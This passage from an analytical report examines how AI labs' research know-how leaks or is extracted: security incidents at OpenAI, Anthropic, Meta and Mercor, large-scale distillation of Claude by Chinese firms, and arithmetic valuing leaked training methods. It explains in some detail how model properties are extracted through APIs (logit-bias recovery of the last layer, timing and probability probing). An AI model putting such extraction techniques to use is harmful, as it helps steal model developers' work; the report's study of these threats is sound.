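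They also judged several routes feasible for the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These were exposed passwords and keys, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking people into granting access), and tampered software packages. All depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Tampering with a lab's hardware before delivery seemed much harder for amateurs, because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

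Figures from outside AI give some support to the emphasis on mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat two from RAND's earlier report: organisations accidentally disclosed the data themselves in more than 11% of reported US data breaches, and about 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved on GitHub contain an unprotected password or key. The rates at AI labs may be higher or lower.

The ratings are expert judgments rather than counts of actual leaks, so a lab can't use them to estimate how often to expect each kind. Each expert answered yes or no to whether a route was feasible, and RAND combined the answers into a score from one to five. The score mainly measures agreement, so a route that every expert thought only just possible would presumably score as highly as one they all considered easy.

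The panel also had little expertise in AI research. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership, three each under human intelligence and hardware security, and only one each under AI research and AI safety. Security specialists can judge whether a stranger could overhear a conversation at a conference, but it takes AI researchers to judge whether what was overheard would help a rival train a better model. Participants' backgrounds seem to have shaped their opinions about defences. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought it essential.

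Finally, the ratings date from May 2025, and attackers have gained better tools since. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that relatively unsophisticated criminals were using AI profitably, including to develop and sell ransomware, and that state-linked groups had used AI agents at every stage of an attack. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by large AI developers. A panel today would probably list more things that an amateur could do with $1,000.

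### The intrusion at OpenAI

The clearest public case of an outsider taking know-how happened at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from a July 2024 New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article relies on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. Fortune (2024) reported the same main points a day later but attributed them to the Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

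OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The article leaves out how the hacker got in, which technologies the stolen discussions covered and whether anyone else received them. A forum thread could contain a complete training recipe or only complaints about a slow cluster. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the theft helped a competitor.

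If other companies follow the executives' reasoning and announce a theft only when it affects customers or partners, they will never announce one that involves only their research. The public learned of this intrusion about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people talked to a newspaper.

### Accidents at Anthropic and Meta

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within days. Fortune (2026) found that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who searched for them. One was a draft post about Mythos, a powerful unannounced model. Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune got in touch, blamed human error in the settings of its publishing system, and described the files as early drafts of content considered for publication. Rivals can learn from a draft announcement what is coming, but they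 are unlikely to learn how to build it.

The other exposure, of the source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, contained more of what RAND would call insights. Claude Code consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and lets it read files and run commands. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among inference insights because they can improve what a finished model achieves. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the company accidentally included a debugging file in a routine public update, and the file led to the tool's full source code. Chaofan Shou, a member of the public, quickly noticed the leak.

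*Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the code totaled more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Users had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it, and engineers were soon explaining how Claude Code worked.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the cause was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. This addresses customers' concerns but reveals little about what competitors gained. Users already had the tool in a scrambled form, so determined outsiders might have worked out parts of it anyway. The code covered the harness but not the training of the underlying model. It is not known what rivals learned from the code or whether any of them used it.

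Meta had a different kind of accident in June 2026, when a programme that recorded employees' computer activity to train AI caused an internal leak, according to *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026). Meta paused the programme after private staff chats were exposed, IBTimes UK reported in *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Neither outlet reported that research methods were among the leaked material. Still, a recording of everything researchers do at their computers would be a second copy of much of a lab's know-how, and extra copies of sensitive data are one of the routes in RAND's catalogue.

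### Mercor and the labs it works for

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from the systems that installed it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

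This breach closely fits the panel's judgment of software supply chains. The attackers tampered with a popular package and waited to see who installed it, so they did not need to single out Mercor, let alone OpenAI.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The gang had reason to exaggerate, since a victim who believes the loss is large is more likely to pay.

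If those reports are right, the breach exposed some of the labs' know-how without anyone entering a lab. Such a contractor learns which skills its customers want to improve, and may also see the tasks they commission and the standards they use to mark the answers. A competitor could learn a good deal about a lab's post-training plans from this material, even without the lab's code.

Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation on 25 June. It called the effect on customer information "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms rather than Mercor's. It said it had given each customer the findings about that customer, but it published no breakdown by customer, so outsiders cannot check whether the effect was very limited or whether the leaked information included research plans.

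Mercor and the press also differ on the commercial damage. Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Two weeks later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both could be true if Meta had already returned, or if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. The labs that stayed presumably know more about what they lost than outsiders do.

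A supplier can also carry know-how between customers without being hacked, because its staff learn from every project. In late November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* described plans for an Asian office that would seek clients including Chinese model developers. Kulikova's Russian-language article *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reported that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two data companies that compete with Mercor, criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The dispute has produced no public evidence that any lab's methods were passed on.

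### What becomes public

The panel ranked people first, yet most of these incidents began with a software package or somebody's mistake. The panel may still be right, because some leaks are far easier to notice than others. Half a million lines of code on a public website will attract attention within hours, and an extortion gang advertises what it has taken. A spy keeps the theft secret, and a researcher who says too much at dinner may never learn that it mattered. Employees do appear in court cases, such as the prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

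Labs also keep some of what they know to themselves. According to Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel through which its six member companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing this privately may well help the companies defend themselves, but it leaves outsiders without a count of incidents, so they can't calculate how common each route is.

### Parties and office windows

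The best-known claim that labs are careless comes from Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He wrote that stealing the labs' secrets took no dramatic spying operation, because a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

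Aschenbrenner had worked at one of these companies, and his description of the route is plausible. Participants in RAND's workshop independently gave a party as a hypothetical example of where a compact idea might leak. But Aschenbrenner names no secret that anyone obtained at a party. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's belief that China already downloads all American AI research every night, but Andreessen himself called this an assumption. The deadline for the prediction passed in 2026. None of the incidents above shows a breakthrough reaching China, although a successful theft might never have come to light.

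Elsewhere in the same essays, Aschenbrenner argues that only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, while more people know the basic idea. This suggests a narrower claim, that party talk would mostly spread the basic idea. That could be enough for a short insight, such as which kind of training to try next, but it would not be enough for a long pipeline. A stranger looking through a window is even less likely to pick up the details that make a pipeline work.

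He also points to quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. People in that business told him an hour's conversation could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms generally keep their secrets. If the comparison holds, the leaks he describes come from the labs' habits more than from the nature of the knowledge. But the comparison may be imperfect, because AI researchers come from a field that published nearly everything until a few years ago.

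Aschenbrenner was also in a dispute with OpenAI, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his version. He wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft of weights or algorithmic secrets by foreign actors. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to board members and received a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI told the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

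The dismissal also shows how hard it can be for a company and one of its own safety researchers to agree on what counts as a secret. The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, but it could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028, which he considered already public.

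Fortune (2025) reported that he has since used the essays as the investment thesis for a hedge fund, so he has a financial interest in forecasts of rapid AI progress, though less obviously in stories about careless laboratories. His dispute with his former employer seems a better reason for caution.

### The Gladstone report

In 2025 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, published a partly redacted report on the vulnerability of American data centres. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote it, spent a year on the research and visited one large data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyber espionage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that officials and data-centre operators told them of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's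 AI data centre.

The public account does not name the company or the attackers, and it describes what they took only as "intellectual property," which could mean weights, training code or something unrelated to AI methods. Even if the account is accurate, the case adds little to what is known about the theft of insights. The report's broader warnings mostly concern sabotage and the theft of weights.

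A former OpenAI researcher also described two weaknesses that could have let attackers steal the company's weights. One remained unfixed for months after somebody reported it on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", that they "appear outdated", and that a committee of its board oversaw a rigorous security programme.

That reply disputes whether the claims describe the company's current practices, but leaves open whether they were true in the past. Some of the researchers Gladstone interviewed agreed that security at the leading labs had improved somewhat over the previous year, though Gladstone still considered it completely inadequate against a state. OpenAI offered no evidence that would let an outsider judge how much had changed, and Gladstone withheld the technical details, which would also have helped attackers.

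## What can outsiders work out from the product itself?

A lab can lose know-how without a leak or a break-in, because anyone who pays for its product can study it. A competitor may learn that something is possible, infer details of the model's design, or copy some of its behaviour. Learning the method that produced the model is much harder, but people who argue publicly about "stealing" AI often don't make this distinction.

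### Knowing that it can be done

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), placed o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad. Rivals now knew that long reasoning improved performance. They also knew roughly how OpenAI had trained the model, because the company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to think productively.

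Knowing that an approach works is valuable even without the details. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for improving its models and can afford to test two of them at full scale. If a competitor already has a working product, the lab can see where to spend its money and has a reason to keep going if its first attempts fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in early 2025.

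But o1's customers could not see which problems OpenAI had trained it on, how the company scored the model's attempts, or what it did when a training run went wrong. They could not read the raw reasoning either. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quotes the company's reasons for hiding it, which included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI also did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning.

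### Measuring a model from outside

Companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports recovering the last layer of several OpenAI models through the company's API.

Just before a language model chooses a token, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

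*z* = *Wx*

Here *x* is the hidden state, *W* is the last layer's table of weights, and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *x* usually has only a few thousand numbers. That count, the model's width, limits how the scores can vary. If the width were two and the vocabulary had three tokens, each set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Anyone who plotted enough of them would see the plane and know that the width was two. For a real model, the attacker collects more sets of scores than the width and calculates how many independent directions they span. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the calculation gave 2,047.

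OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the score of any token, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to raise unlikely tokens until they appeared among the most likely, then calculated their original scores.

The team recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity about coordinates. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $200, and the team estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the results. The team withheld GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at OpenAI's request.

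According to an accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. It warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could combine logit bias with reported probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack would not have worked on its models.

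The same trick probably can't recover a whole model, because it depends on the last layer being a plain multiplication and the layers beneath are more complicated. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Competitors were probably more interested in the width, because wider models tend to have more weights overall.

Most commercial providers now report, at most, the probability of the token the model produced. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this is still enough to estimate a model's width. They gave models odd strings of characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which many different tokens could plausibly follow. By sampling each prompt repeatedly, they collected probabilities for the same tokens under many prompts and used these to estimate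 the width. They also timed how long each model took to begin its answer, which depends on its number of layers and overall size. Across 32 open models, the average error was 23% for width. For models with at least three billion weights, it was about 53% for the number of layers and the total number of weights.

But the restrictions have made the attack far more expensive. Ellis and colleagues needed more than 200 billion tokens for each model with billions of weights. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000, or over ten thousand times what Carlini's team paid for ada or babbage.

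Response times can also reveal a model's architecture. Many providers save their calculations on text they have already processed, so a repeated passage takes less time. OpenAI's embedding model turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used these timing differences to find evidence that the model was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not made public. In that design, each token draws only on the tokens before it.

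Two other methods need only the model's written answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 facts that they cannot work out by reasoning, many of them obscure, such as the year a minor museum opened. A model has to store such facts in its weights, so larger models get more of them right. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, and its estimates of a model's size have a margin of about threefold in either direction. A model estimated at 600 billion weights might have 200 billion or 1.8 trillion.

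In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) instead asked models to continue passages from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and calculated a minimum size from how often they got the next word right. The minimum was 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The true figures could be much higher, since the method also gave 111 billion for a Xiaomi model known to have a trillion.

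A competitor can use such an estimate to guess what a model costs to run, but it reveals little about how to train one. To learn a lab's rule for splitting compute between model size and training data, for example, the competitor would also need to know the number of training tokens.

### Copying what a model does

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. It copies abilities without requiring any knowledge of the teacher's design. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that distillation is now commonly used to generate training data automatically. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Google does with Gemini Flash, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model to compete with it, which the leading American labs forbid in their terms of service.

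Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
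| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but its prompts are the most interesting for a lab that hides its model's reasoning. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind the answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek could then train a model on this reconstruction, although it may differ from the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

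Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also sells a competing product and argues in the same post for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

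Anthropic later accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), and OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, but researchers said the claims lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

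In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. China's commerce ministry spokesperson defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. That is true of the technique, but it doesn't address the claim that the Chinese companies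 used fraudulent accounts.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helped but was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept pace. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including innovation by Chinese researchers and theft by other routes.

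The published evidence fits Toner's view better. The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these show only that the companies wanted the data. To measure how much the data helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, and nobody outside those companies can do that. The agencies may have secret evidence, but their published account contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after that period, and well after the original R1.

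A rough calculation also suggests that distillation supplements the rest of training. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a ten-trillion-token pretraining dataset. The average is a guess, and coding sessions can run much longer, but even ten times as much text would not replace pretraining. The exchanges could make a large difference in post-training, which needs far less text. Toner likewise said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but not steal a whole model.

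Distillation does not directly reveal how the teacher model acquired its skills. A student model may learn to fix a certain kind of software bug from Claude's answers, but its developers learn nothing about how Claude was trained to do it. They will probably need Claude's successor to train their model in the next skill, which may be why MiniMax switched models so quickly. Seeing the raw reasoning would bring them somewhat closer to the method, because it shows how a model divides up a problem and checks its work, but not how the lab rewarded that behaviour during training. Toner thought distillation might count as taking a trade secret if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data, but that legal question remains open.

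### What leaves a trace

The next table applies these distinctions to some of the insights described earlier, including the invented example of saving hard training text for the end of a run.

| Insight | What an outsider may notice | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | Slower but better answers to hard problems | The training problems, the scoring and the settings |
| A larger or smaller model | Its approximate size | The reason the lab chose that size |
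| A faster way to run a model | Quicker answers or lower prices | Whether better software, better chips or a price war explains them |
| Hard text late in training | A somewhat better or cheaper model | Any sign that the order of the text was responsible |
| Failed experiments | Nothing | All of it |

Insights that change what customers experience are therefore the hardest to keep secret, at least in outline, because the lab has to reveal them to profit from them. Methods that only make training cheaper can stay hidden as long as staff and suppliers keep quiet, because very different training runs may produce models that look much the same to a customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a subtle training trick of this kind as virtually invisible from outside. Security inside the lab protects these methods much more than anything the lab does to its API.

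### The cost of hiding more

A lab can make its product reveal less, but each restriction also makes it less useful to customers. Developers had legitimate uses for logit bias, such as controlling what kind of text a model produces. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for them to see why the model gave a particular answer, which is partly why Willison objected to OpenAI's decision to hide it.

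Hiding a model's reasoning can also make the model work less well. Many applications call a model repeatedly and pass along the earlier conversation each time. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that developers can't pass along reasoning they never receive, so GPT-5 seems less capable in their applications than in ChatGPT. OpenAI now offers a newer interface that stores the reasoning on its own servers and supplies it to the model on the next call. This restores the performance, but developers have to let OpenAI keep track of the conversation.

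Detecting distillation is difficult because a single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The company becomes suspicious when it sees tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers, and that focusing narrowly on distillation could divert resources from other threats, such as hacking.

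The three security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. Anthropic is also developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful to distillers, and says it wants to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers. If a lab altered its answers to a customer it wrongly suspected, that customer would pay for worse answers and might never find out.

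## How much can one leaked insight save a competitor?

A method that only makes training cheaper is hard to detect from outside, but it is the easiest kind of insight to value. If a rival learns how to train the same model with less compute, the leak is worth at least the cost of the compute saved. Researchers also use such compute savings to measure how fast the whole field improves.

### Measuring progress in compute

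Suppose a lab needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance with an old method, and only *C*/*k* with a new one. Researchers call *k* the compute-equivalent gain. If the new method halves the compute needed, *k* is two. The lab can also keep its original budget and train a model that would have taken 2*C* with the old method, so its effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by *k*.

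Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this to the history of the field. They gathered more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, training data and error at predicting standard collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla team's formula for prediction error and let model size *N* and training data *D* count for more each year:

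*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are rates the team estimated from the data. If a newer model predicts text as well as an older one with more weights and more data, the difference counts in the formula as better methods. Compute is roughly 6*ND*, so effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b*.

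On this measure, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The calculation treated all labs as having equally good methods at any given date, so it left out the differences that make a secret worth stealing. It also could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better data.

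Newer estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest pair to the newest gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to reconstruct the gains from 2012 to 2023 and estimated about 2.1-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale built from 38 benchmarks, and their main method gave about sixfold a year.

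The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It measures how quickly developers can match performance that others have already reached. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median gain was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Critics pointed out that the results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level of performance, and that newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can distil the leader's model and may pick up some of its methods, so the figure already includes the effect of leaks to some extent.

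Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. Ho's best guess, which now included post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold, though Ho said the guess might change from day to day.

### A billion-dollar training run

Suppose a lab plans to spend $1 billion on the compute for a training run, and then learns a rival's method for halving that compute. It can train the same model for $500 million. To express the gain as time, let *r* be the factor by which the field improves each year. A gain of *k* is then worth

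*t* = 12 × ln *k* / ln *r* months.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a method that halves the compute needed for training equals about 7.6 months of algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, so the leak also gives the lab about as much as five more months of growth in its training compute. Both figures describe the same gain, so adding them would count it twice.

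The number of months depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress we use.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Months that a halving of compute is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7× | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 4 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 |

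A given method saves a competitor less time when the field moves faster, because the competitor would have found an equal improvement sooner anyway. The saving on the run is $500 million in every row.

A competitor might not keep that saving. In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold a year, while the amount companies are willing to spend has risen about tenfold. A lab that learned the method would therefore probably still spend its $1 billion and train a better model. Without the method, that model would have cost $2 billion, so a lab determined to have it would save $1 billion.

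With a budget *B*, a *k*-fold gain saves a lab *B*(1 − 1/*k*) if it trains the model it had planned. If the lab keeps its budget and trains a better model, the gain saves it the extra *B*(*k* − 1) it would otherwise have had to spend to train that model. For a tenfold gain on a $1 billion budget, the first figure is $900 million and the second is $9 billion, so anyone who puts a price on a secret needs to say which they mean.

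Even $500 million is modest by the largest labs' standards. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, so $500 million would have covered about five days. The comparison is a little unfair, since compute spending also pays for experiments and for answering customers' questions. The competitor could also reuse the method in later runs while it stayed useful, and would avoid the cost of searching for it.

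### What single methods have been worth

Few individual methods halve the compute for a training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested some common ones by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute by less than half, and the choice among common schedules for adjusting the weights made almost no difference.

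The gains also overlapped. The full set of improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. A thief who steals several methods should therefore expect less than the product of their separate gains, and less still if their own lab already uses some of them.

A few methods have been worth much more, and some of these help large labs more than small ones. In the same experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from this that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. That is a very long extrapolation from small experiments, and Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer's gain was only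 about sevenfold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. But if the gain does grow with scale, a leak could be worth far more to a company with a large data centre than a small experiment would suggest.

The next table applies the arithmetic to several methods, assuming a $1 billion budget and threefold yearly progress. It includes the invented example of saving hard training text for the end of a run.

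| Method | Gain | Saving on the planned run | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard text and smaller adjustments late in training (invented) | 1.25× | $200 million | 2 |
| A typical component of a transformer | Under 2× | Under $500 million | Under 8 |
| Chinchilla's rule for splitting compute | 2× to 4× | $500 million to $750 million | 8 to 15 |
| The transformer | About 7× | About $860 million | 22 |
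| Training models to reason at length | About 10× on some tests | About $900 million | 25 |

The figure for Chinchilla's rule comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, and Gundlach and colleagues found a similar figure of 3.7-fold. The figure for reasoning comes from a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an advance as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

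The last three methods are among the most important of the past decade, so they are a poor guide to how much an average leak would save. Someone who copied a random page of a lab's research notes probably wouldn't find anything that gave even a 1.25-fold saving.

Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may also come from data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text collections gave a 12-fold gain over six years, and better model recipes gave 3.7-fold. The two together gave only about 15-fold, so here too the gains overlapped. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data mattered more, but noted signs that other methods were starting to contribute more than in previous years.

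If this holds at larger scales, the most valuable thing to steal might be a lab's method for choosing and cleaning text. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. A trick that stops a run on a hundred thousand chips from collapsing halfway could save most of the budget, yet it might show no gain in a small experiment where nothing collapses.

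### Is there a "secret sauce"?

All these estimates concern particular methods or the field as a whole, so they don't show whether some companies have better methods than others. This matters because a leak is worth little if the recipient's own methods are just as good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for differences between companies' methods in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

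For each model they took *y*, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this regression:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ *c* + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder. On the right, β₀ is a constant and *c* is training compute. The other terms account for performance that compute does not explain.

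| Term | What it represents | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| β_c log₁₀ *c* | The effect of more training compute | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
| δ_t | Progress shared by all developers in a given period | A 7.5-fold gain from early 2023 to late 2024 |
| ν_j | A developer's average advantage, or "secret sauce" | Up to 61-fold between developers |
| ε | Whatever else is different about one model | 41-fold between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer |

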